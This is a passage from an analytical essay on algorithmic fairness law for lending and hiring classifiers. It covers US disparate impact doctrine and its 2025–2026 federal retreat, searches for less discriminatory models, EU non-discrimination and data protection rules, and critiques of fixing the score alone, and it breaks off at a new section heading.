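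Other corrections depend more on how courts read *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. That case concerned the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI, so it doesn't directly govern a private lender, but it makes a broad appeal to social benefits a much less promising defense of racial classifications.

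Barocas and Selbst saw *Ricci* as a serious obstacle, because an employer that finds a racial gap and changes its model in response may be doing what New Haven did. Kim (2022) reads the case more narrowly in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. New Haven withdrew results from particular people who had already taken the exam, whereas an engineer who revises a model before anyone uses it takes nothing away from anyone. The Court allowed employers to consider, while designing a test, how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Kim also objects to calling every race-aware step affirmative action, because some steps, such as removing a feature that leads to inaccurate predictions about Black applicants, correct a mistake without giving anyone a preference.

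In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends a more direct use of race. Suppose frequent changes of address predict default in one racial group but not in another. A model that includes race can count those changes for the first group and ignore them for the second. Hellman argues that the law doesn't forbid every use of a racial classification, and that using race to decide which other traits to rely on may be permissible. Her argument has to be limited to that use, because a general permission to use race for accuracy would let a lender that otherwise knew only applicants' district and bank give everyone in group B a score of 0.44 and refuse them all.

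Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are more pessimistic about the courts. They expect judges to regard many technical corrections as affirmative action, and look for a legal basis for them in cases on government contracts. In those cases, a public body could use race to remedy discrimination if it had specific evidence that it had contributed to that discrimination and kept the remedy proportionate. This basis is still available in principle, since the Office of Legal Counsel accepts race-based remedies for specific, identified violations of the law, but it does not support equal rates as a general target. A lender would have to estimate how much of the gap its own discrimination had caused, and in the worked example that could be none of it.

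Kim's argument is the most useful of these to engineers because it defends work done before a model goes into use. It gives much less support to group thresholds, which hold new applicants to different standards according to race.

### Which corrections carry the most risk

Courts have mostly ruled on exams, admissions and contracts, so any ranking of the technical methods is an inference from those cases and the statutes.

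| Correction | Where it uses the trait | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better labels or fuller credit files | only to check the results | low |
| Choosing among models that don't use the trait | only to compare the models' effects | fairly low, but disputed |
| Reweighing, penalties and constraints | in training | moderate, and higher if the classifier learns to use proxies |
| Relabeling | in training | higher, because it changes people's recorded outcomes by group |
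| Repair by rank within a group, or group thresholds | in each decision | high, and the 1991 act forbids it for employment tests |
| Thresholds based on an estimate of the person's group | in each decision, through proxies | high |

A rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal credit regulator, has increased the risk for lenders since July 2026. Under the rule, neutral criteria now count as disparate treatment if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected trait. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

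This wording could cover some classifiers that never take the trait as an input. In the earlier example, a lender narrowed the gap by refusing people in the middle income band whose district and bank suggested that they belonged to group A. A regulator could argue that the lender used both features as proxies to favor group B. Lipton and colleagues criticized such classifiers for satisfying anti-classification only formally, and these classifiers may now violate the regulation too.

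The same rule restricts "special purpose credit programs", which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows to consider protected traits in order to meet special social needs. These programs used to be the clearest legal way for a lender to apply a lower threshold to a disadvantaged group. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for them. The requirements for nonprofit lenders' programs and for programs authorized by law have not changed.

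### The search for less discriminatory models

Learned classifiers could make the third step of the disparate impact test easier for plaintiffs. Training involves many arbitrary choices, such as the order of the records or which of two similar features to keep. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

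Suppose the lender retrains its classifier on a different set of features and gets these results.

| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved | 800 | 700 |
| Group A: approved and repaid | 580 | 530 |
| Group B: approved | 500 | 560 |
| Group B: approved and repaid | 340 | 370 |
| Correct decisions, out of 2,000 | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.625 | 0.80 |

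If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, both models make a profit of 540 units. The alternative model satisfies the four-fifths rule, and the lender applies that model the same way to everyone without knowing anyone's group.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that firms should have a duty to look for such models before they start using a model, because the firm has the data and the plaintiff usually doesn't. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that once the outcomes are known, anyone can construct a rule that would have worked better on those particular people. A fair comparison therefore needs data that wasn't used to build either model.

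A plaintiff rarely has the money to train a rival to a large commercial model. Cen, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a cheaper method based on a scaling law, a formula for how results change as models grow. For each gap in selection rates, their formula gives an upper bound on the lowest prediction loss a model can achieve. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the data, fits the formula to them and extrapolates to the size of the contested model. If that model does clearly worse than the resulting curve, a less discriminatory model with similar performance probably exists. In simulations, the formula held even when the conditions of its proof were violated. But the curve is only evidence that a better model exists, and a court may want to see one that the employer could adopt.

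A firm has a different problem, because it could go on retraining forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as a question of when to stop. A simple calculation shows how a firm could answer it. Suppose the firm has trained *n* equally accurate models at random and kept the one with the smallest gap. If a share *p* of all the models it could train in this way had a smaller gap still, the probability that it would have missed every one of them is

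(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The chance that 300 attempts all miss the best 1% of models the search could produce is 4.9%. The firm can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred further attempts would beat its best model. Hays and colleagues' method also gives an upper bound on how much a longer search could gain, and updates that bound as the search continues, so the firm can show a court why it stopped.

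The guarantee covers only the training procedure the firm chose. A lender that trains only on short credit files could search thoroughly and still miss a better model that uses rent payment records. A court should therefore ask what data and methods the firm considered, as well as how many models it trained.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department repealed the parts of its Title VI regulations that made recipients of federal money liable for disparate impact. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that the department did not ask for public comment, and lists the Departments of Transportation, the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture among those that made similar changes.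 The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance to examiners and temporarily stopped its fair-lending examinations, according to the law firm Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*.

The CFPB proposed a similar change for credit in November 2025. Its Regulation B had said since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to lenders. The bureau received more than 60,000 comments in 32 days, but its final rule of April 22, 2026, was substantially the same as the proposal and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change matters most for credit cards, personal loans, some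 car loans and some business credit, because the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations are challenging the rule in court. One of them is SolasAI, which sells software that searches for less discriminatory models. The challengers did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21. Written arguments will continue until January 2027. The main dispute is over the statute's wording. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its wording refers to effects as well as motives and this reading fits the law's purpose. The credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. NCLC argues that Congress modeled this prohibition on *Griggs* and left the regulation in place for decades. Consumer Finance Monitor replies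 that the statute lacks the usual language about effects and that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. The history favors the challengers, but the statute's text supports them less than Title VII's would.

### The Justice Department's opinion and its critics

Title VII is harder for an agency to reinterpret because Congress wrote the three-step test into the statute. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. In its view, employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it, so the government is pressuring them to discriminate. It concluded that disparate impact should serve only to detect practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination, and set three limits:

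- An employer need show only that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job-related.
- The plaintiff must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- The plaintiff must offer an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost. If this is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

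Under these limits, almost any classifier with some predictive power would pass the second step of the test. The third step could still matter, because the alternative model in the table is as accurate and profitable as the original, and the Office accepts that refusing an alternative with no drawbacks can suggest a discriminatory motive. If the alternative made 1,475 correct decisions instead of 1,480, the employer could keep the original.

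Under the opinion, an employer that finds such an alternative could be accused of discriminating if it refuses the alternative, but also if it adopts it to narrow the racial gap. The Office maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The Office based this view partly on a dissent by Justice Alito in a case that the Supreme Court had declined to hear.

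Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that Title VII doesn't require racial proportionality, and that the Office has no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate (essay abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). Former leaders of the EEOC object that the Office relied heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and ignored how the majority had reconciled the two doctrines (summarized by the law firm Husch Blackwell in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026).

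*Ricci* gives the Office one example of an employer, New Haven, that acted on race because it feared a suit. But New Haven lost, so existing law already prohibited the response that worries the Office. The Office's reading of business necessity is the hardest part of its position to defend, because the statute requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related, while the Office presumes that it is. The Office has a stronger case when it asks for some limits, because in the 2015 housing case the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

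Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate impact law gives employers one of their few legal reasons to check that automated hiring tools measure what a job requires. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, cites a settlement the agency won for women a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

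The EEOC has since withdrawn its guidelines on affirmative action. It has also withdrawn its advice on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). In December it voted 2–1 to stop collecting the workforce data it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

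The EEOC next plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that a final rule is scheduled for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Disparate impact claims would still be available after withdrawal, but employers would lose the standard method for proving that a test is job-related. An employer whose classifier produces unequal results across groups could therefore find its defense harder to prepare.

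### What binds agencies and what binds courts

| Law | Decisions covered | Basis for disparate impact claims | Federal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | jobs | the statute, since 1991 | liability only where intent is likely |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | jobs, for people aged 40 and over | Supreme Court, 2005 | not addressed in the June opinion |
| Fair Housing Act | housing and mortgages | Supreme Court, 2015 | proposal to repeal the housing department's rule |
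| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | all credit | Regulation B, until July 2026 | no liability |
| Title VI | federally funded programs | agency regulations | several agencies have repealed theirs |

An executive order directs federal agencies, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions guide them, but neither can amend a statute or bind a court. A rejected job applicant can therefore still sue under Title VII even if the EEOC won't bring such cases, and the judge will apply the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and the Supreme Court's decisions.

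Regulation B, by contrast, is a formal rule that lenders must follow unless a court sets it aside. But since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under the credit statute, but would have to persuade the court that the CFPB has misread the statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue under Title VI's disparate impact regulations, so enforcement depended on the agencies that are now repealing them.

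### Workday and the states

*Mobley v. Workday* is a private case about automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates. The Office of Legal Counsel's argument is about race and other traits in Title VII, and the Office expressly left age aside, so a court that accepted the argument could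 still hear the age claim.

State law has become more important as federal enforcement has declined. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by automated systems in lending, hiring and other important decisions. The legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that drops this duty. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review of unfavorable decisions.

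Other states have kept rules about unequal effects. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected traits. California's employment regulations cover automated decisions, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the ratios between groups' selection rates, but sets no minimum ratio. A national employer may therefore have to measure disparities for one state even if no federal agency asks about them. Executive Order 14281 also directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws.

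States have already applied such rules to lenders. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

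## What European law requires and forbids

American regulators could stop applying the disparate impact rule to most consumer credit by rewriting a regulation. In the European Union, four equality directives themselves ban the rule's nearest counterpart, indirect discrimination, and every member state must put them into its own law. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) sets out what the directives cover.

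| Directive | Protected traits | Jobs | Goods and services, including loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial Equality (2000) | race and ethnic origin | yes | yes |
| Employment (2000) | religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | yes | no |
| Gender Access (2004) | sex | no | yes |
| Gender Equality (2006) | sex | yes | no |

EU directives protect a loan applicant from discrimination based on race or sex, but not age, religion or disability. The directives set minimum standards, and many member states go further.

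### Direct discrimination and Test-Achats

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected trait. It is lawful only where legislation expressly allows it, such as when a job genuinely requires a person of a particular sex. As with disparate treatment, making an accurate prediction is not a defense.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this principle to insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). The Gender Access Directive had let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. A Belgian consumer association challenged this exemption, and the Court struck it down because it could have postponed equal treatment indefinitely. Since December 21, 2012, insurers have had to offer men and women the same premiums on new contracts, however well sex predicts claims.

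The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still allow insurers to use features that correlate with sex, if those features are risk factors in their own right. A car insurer can charge more for a car with a powerful engine even though more men drive such cars. Pope and Sydnor's averaging seems to fit the ruling well, because the insurer uses sex to estimate the model but charges a man and a woman with the same features the same price.

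Germany carried out the directives mainly through its General Act on Equal Treatment of 2006, which covers race and ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity. The ban on ethnic discrimination covers loans offered to the public, but for the other traits, sections 19 and 20 cover only private insurance and "mass business", meaning contracts that a company makes many times on similar terms with little regard to who the customer is. A loan that depends on an individual credit check may not count as mass business. For traits other than ethnicity, a company may also treat customers differently if it has an objective reason, and an insurer may price by age if it follows recognized actuarial principles. Baumann and Rumberger point out that freedom of contract lets a company refuse a customer without giving a reason, which can make discrimination hard to notice. If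 a claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, section 22 requires the company to disprove it.

The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, which remains in force after Brexit, also bans direct and indirect discrimination in both jobs and services.

### When a proxy makes discrimination direct

Wachter and colleagues expected classifiers to produce few cases of direct discrimination. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that lawyers have focused too narrowly on indirect discrimination and that some widely used algorithms may discriminate directly. The difference matters in court because a lender can justify indirect discrimination as proportionate but usually cannot defend direct discrimination in this way.

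Their argument builds on cases such as *James v Eastleigh* (1990). A British council let people of pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Mr. James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Has analysis of AI systems' potentially discriminatory impact been too narrow* explains that using an inherently discriminatory criterion like this one is direct discrimination even if the decision-maker never thought about the trait. A company accused of direct discrimination has to show that the trait was not the reason for its decision, which is very difficult if it does not understand its own model.

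*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests for such cases: whether the model contains a proxy that is inseparable from a protected trait, and whether the model uses that proxy to decide. In the lending example with two districts and two banks, the features together predict the group correctly for 90% of applicants. A court might find this proxy too loose to count as inseparable, because pension age separated men from women perfectly between the ages of 60 and 64.

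However, a proxy need not cover every member of a protected group for its use to be direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, though most female applicants are not pregnant. By the same reasoning, a hiring program that marked down graduates of women's colleges could discriminate directly. A loose proxy can also lead to liability if the reason for using it was ethnic. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian power company had placed electricity meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district. The Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to ethnic origin.

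Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue instead that a person discriminates directly if she treats someone adversely and regards that person's protected trait as a factor in favor of doing so. Under this definition, most learned proxies would probably not count as direct discrimination, because neither the lender nor its engineers need to regard the trait as a reason for anything. Mr. James's case would not count either, which is a serious problem if the definition is meant to describe current law.

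A broad view of proxies would also restrict attempts to help disadvantaged groups. The ban on direct discrimination protects members of every group, so if a lender narrowed the gap by refusing people whose district and bank suggested they were in group A, those people could also claim direct discrimination.

### Indirect discrimination and proportionality

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the decision-maker cannot justify the rule. Claimants must show that the rule causes or is likely to cause harm, that the harm falls significantly on a protected group, and that the harm is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. The burden of proof then moves to the defendant. A court may also shift the burden if the defendant refuses to release information the claimant needs.

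The Court of Justice set out the standard for justification in *Bilka* (1986), a case about a German department store that excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme. The measure must meet a real need of the business and be both suitable and necessary for meeting it. The lender in the worked example could argue, much as it would in an American court, that it needs to limit defaults and that its score helps. It would find necessity harder to show if a claimant produced an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, which would also help a plaintiff in an American court. Wachter and colleagues add that economic reasons alone are unlikely to be enough.

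### Why there is no four-fifths rule

The directives set no numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage", and the Court has not set a general one. Its judgments use phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" women than men. In cases about part-time workers, it found apparent discrimination where women made up 87% or 87.9% of those affected. In *Nolte* (1995), an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that 60% would probably be too little. Group B makes up 71% of the people the lender refuses, so these cases do not clearly settle whether the group's claim would succeed.

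In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court considered a British rule that workers needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. It said the best approach was to compare the shares of men and women who met the requirement. These were 77.4% and 68.9%, and the Court thought the difference too small. The ratio is 0.89, so the rule would also have passed the American four-fifths test. But 31.1% of women failed the requirement against 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to be left without protection. The Court accepted that a smaller gap could count if it was persistent and fairly constant over a long period.

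Judges also distrust statistics, which may be unavailable or may favor whichever side can afford an expert. They can sometimes find a disadvantage without statistics. When a German state gave preference to applicants who had done military service, the Court held that this obviously disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve.

Courts are less flexible about combinations of traits. In *Parris* (2016), an Irish lecturer's pension scheme would pay his surviving partner only if the couple had formalized their relationship before he turned 60. The law had not let same-sex couples of his age do so. The Court held that a rule cannot discriminate through the combined effect of age and sexual orientation if it does not discriminate on either ground alone. A classifier that used only neutral features and passed fairness tests for race and sex separately might therefore escape a claim of indirect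 discrimination even if it rejected every Black woman, which is the kind of gerrymandering Kearns and colleagues described.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate fairness under EU law. A judge has to decide whom the rule applies to, whom to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence counts, and the answers depend on the case and the country. Engineers who built a fixed tolerance for disparity into their software would take these decisions away from courts without democratic authority.

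They still want courts to receive consistent statistics, because people rarely notice when a classifier treats them worse than others. They criticize a test implicit in many judgments, which they call negative dominance, because it gives minorities less protection on account of their smaller numbers. Under this test, the protected group must make up most of those harmed. Suppose a company has 100 White and 10 Black employees, and a new policy harms all 10 Black employees. If the policy also harmed 10 White employees, it would pass the test, because Black employees would be only half of those harmed.

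Their alternative is conditional demographic disparity. Among people who share some legitimate attribute *R*, let *D<sub>R</sub>* be the protected group's share of those refused and *A<sub>R</sub>* its share of those approved. There is a disparity if

*D<sub>R</sub>* > *A<sub>R</sub>*.

This is closely related to conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates instead of shares. Suppose half of the lender's 2,000 applicants want small loans and half want large ones.

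| | Group A: approved, refused | Group B: approved, refused | B's share of those approved | B's share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 720, 80 | 160, 40 | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Large loans | 80, 120 | 340, 460 | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| All loans | 800, 200 | 500, 500 | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| Average of the two kinds | | | 49.6% | 56.3% |

Without conditioning on the kind of loan, the disparity is 33 points. It falls to about 7 points when averaged over the two kinds of loan, because group B applied more often for the loans that the lender usually refuses. The rows also show a disparity of 15 points in small loans, which the average partly hides.

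As with conditional parity, the result depends on which attributes count as legitimate, and the disparity would disappear if a court accepted the lender's score as one of them. Wachter and colleagues leave this choice to judges. They present the measure as evidence and set no threshold for passing.

The size of the disparity can also mislead. In one of their examples, an employer refuses to hire men with beards. About 37% of British men have facial hair, and 0.8% of people in England and Wales are Sikh. If every Sikh man has a beard, Sikhs are about 2% of the men the rule excludes and none of those it accepts. The disparity is only about 2 points, even though the rule excludes every Sikh man. It would help a court to ask for the selection rates too.

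### Do error-rate criteria preserve bias?

In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to replace exams canceled during the pandemic. It adjusted students' grades to fit their school's past results, so strong students at historically weak schools received lower grades than they deserved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, observe that the algorithm worked as its designers intended. After a public outcry, the authorities used teachers' predictions instead, but this did not address the unequal schooling behind the past results.

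Wachter and colleagues use the case to distinguish two kinds of fairness criteria. A criterion is "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduced every label in the records would always satisfy it. Equalized odds and equal opportunity are bias preserving. Statistical parity is "bias transforming", because it can require decisions that differ from the records. They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, so a decision-maker who relies on a bias-preserving criterion may have to justify the remaining gap. They recommend bias-transforming criteria instead.

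The ban on indirect discrimination creates a duty to justify a gap, which is much weaker than a duty to remove it. In *Bilka*, the Court refused to require employers to design pension schemes around the family responsibilities that keep many women from qualifying. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) notes that differences in education can justify a selection procedure even if past discrimination helped to cause them. A lender with accurate repayment records would therefore have a serious defense.

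The label "bias preserving" is also a criticism only to the extent that the records are biased. If they are accurate, equalized odds preserves a real difference in repayment, and defenders of parity and their critics disagree about whether that is morally objectionable. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that computer scientists and lawyers often leave such moral assumptions unstated. Parity has dangers too, as the three researchers who proposed the label later showed in their work on leveling down.

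### Positive action and group thresholds

Under EU law, a preference for one group, such as a lower threshold for group B, counts as positive action when it aims to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected trait. The directives allow member states to adopt positive action but do not require it, and some national laws do not extend it to private companies. Section 5 of the German act permits positive action if the measures are suitable and appropriate.

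The Court of Justice has mostly ruled on preferences for women in jobs:

- *Kalanke* (1995): the Court rejected a rule that automatically promoted the woman when a man and a woman were equally qualified and women were underrepresented.
- *Marschall* (1997): it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider whether reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favor.
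- *Abrahamsson* (2000): it rejected a rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

The Court has been more lenient about access to training. In *Badeck* (2000) it allowed minimum shares for women, though again only with an individual assessment of every candidate.

Most group thresholds would be hard to defend under these rulings. The equalized-odds rule described earlier refuses 110 people in group A with a score of 0.6 and approves 124 in group B with a score of 0.2. If the score measures qualification, this resembles *Abrahamsson*. Parity at 80% resembles *Kalanke*, because the lender would automatically approve 300 people in group B with a score of 0.2 and refuse everyone in group A with that score.

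A narrower preference, used only to choose between people with equal scores, might be lawful. If the lender can make only 1,000 loans, it will approve all 700 people who score 0.8 and must choose 300 of the 600 who score 0.6. Preferring group B among those 600 would give each group 500 loans without increasing expected defaults. The lender would still have to let individual circumstances override the preference, as in *Marschall*, so someone would have to review the cases. Real scores rarely tie, and Weerts and colleagues ask whether candidates with scores of 0.90 and 0.92 are equally qualified, since a score's apparent precision can hide how uncertain it is. Courts also might not apply rulings about jobs to loans in the same way.

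Weerts and colleagues think that lawyers too readily classify fairness corrections as positive action. The Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute replied that the adjustment would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act against discrimination. On this view, correcting a biased measurement or an inaccurate prediction prevents discrimination without giving anyone a special advantage.

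This argument is persuasive if the lender has recorded late payments as defaults only in group B, because a correction then makes decisions more accurate. It is less persuasive if the scores are calibrated in both groups, as in the worked example. Weerts and colleagues would reply that the original rule isn't neutral either, since someone chose what to predict and which errors to tolerate. That is a reason to examine those choices, but it doesn't show that a person with a 20% chance of repaying is as qualified as one with a 60% chance.

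### The data that corrections need

A lender cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating which applicants belong to each group. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits companies from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits sex and age, although Baumann and Rumberger describe it as essentially the German act's list with some additions. A lender can therefore check for a gap between men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but needs an exception to check for ethnic bias. Explicit consent is one exception, but applicants who agree to reveal their ethnicity may differ from those who don't.

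Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created another exception. It allowed providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or have them developed, to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The exception did not cover other systems, or companies that only used a system someone else had supplied.

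*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) of the AI Act with a new Article 4a on July 27, 2026. Providers of high-risk systems keep their exception for processing sensitive personal data. Companies that use these systems, and providers and users of all other AI systems and models, may now also process such data to look for and correct bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as when a lender retrains its classifier on the loans it chose to make. It does not require the newly covered companies to look for bias.

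The European Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary. The EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026, as National Law Review reports, and lawmakers restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet the same conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
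- Technical limits restrict any reuse of the data, and the company protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

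The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rest of the GDPR continues to apply.

These conditions suit some corrections better than others. A lender that reweighs its data or trains its model under constraints can delete the data on the trait afterwards. A lender that uses group thresholds needs that data for every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with a temporary exception, at least for ethnicity. The ban on sharing would also make it difficult for a credit bureau to send lenders ethnic data to correct their own models. A lender that has deleted the data will have to collect more to check later whether the correction still works.

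Article 4a already applies, but the duties it is meant to support do not yet. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine training data for bias. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market or in use by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. A lender with an old classifier might therefore hesitate to add a fairness correction, in case a regulator treated it as a significant change. The equality directives contain no such exemption for older systems, so an applicant can challenge the classifier now.

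## Whether correcting the classifier helps the people it judges

A lender can correct its classifier lawfully, lose little accuracy, and still leave the people it judges no better off. Some critics expect this to be the usual result, because they think engineers adjust the score when the injustice lies in the institutions and decisions around it.

### The case for changing something else

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social systems such as employment and criminal justice, not of the tools those systems use. Programmers learn to treat software as a box with inputs and outputs, and to write code that works in any setting. Fairness researchers adopted both habits when they began applying a fixed criterion to any classifier and checking the results.

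In a bail hearing, however, the defendant's outcome depends on the judge's decision. Judges may follow a risk score, ignore it, or depart from it more readily for some defendants than for others. A vendor who promises that certain thresholds will keep the racial gap below a limit is therefore also making a promise about how judges will use the scores. Loan officers raise the same problem. Suppose the lender in the worked example sets its classifier to approve 50% of each group, which achieves parity, but its officers overrule one approval in ten in group A and one in five in group B. The actual approval rates are then 45% and 40%, but an audit of the classifier alone would find no gap.

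This objection is a reason to audit more widely, not to stop making corrections. Selbst and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, that no formula about outcomes can capture what discrimination is. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, although the outcome is the same. They also warn against "solutionism", which UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* defines as failing to recognize that the best solution may not involve technology.

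Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* criticizes comparing the actual world with an ideal one. For example, someone imagines a just society in which both groups get loans at the same rate, sees that the actual rates differ, and tries to equalize them. But in the just society, members of group B would also have the incomes to repay. Approving 80% of them today gives them the loans but not the incomes. The comparison also doesn't show who caused the gap or who should act on it. The responsibility to act may fall to employers or the government rather than the lender.

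Green would reform the decision instead of the score. If unequal scores reflect past injustice, he recommends letting less depend on them or reducing the harm a bad score causes. A lender could offer low-scoring applicants smaller loans with gentler terms for late payment, so that a default would do less damage.

### What a loan does to later scores

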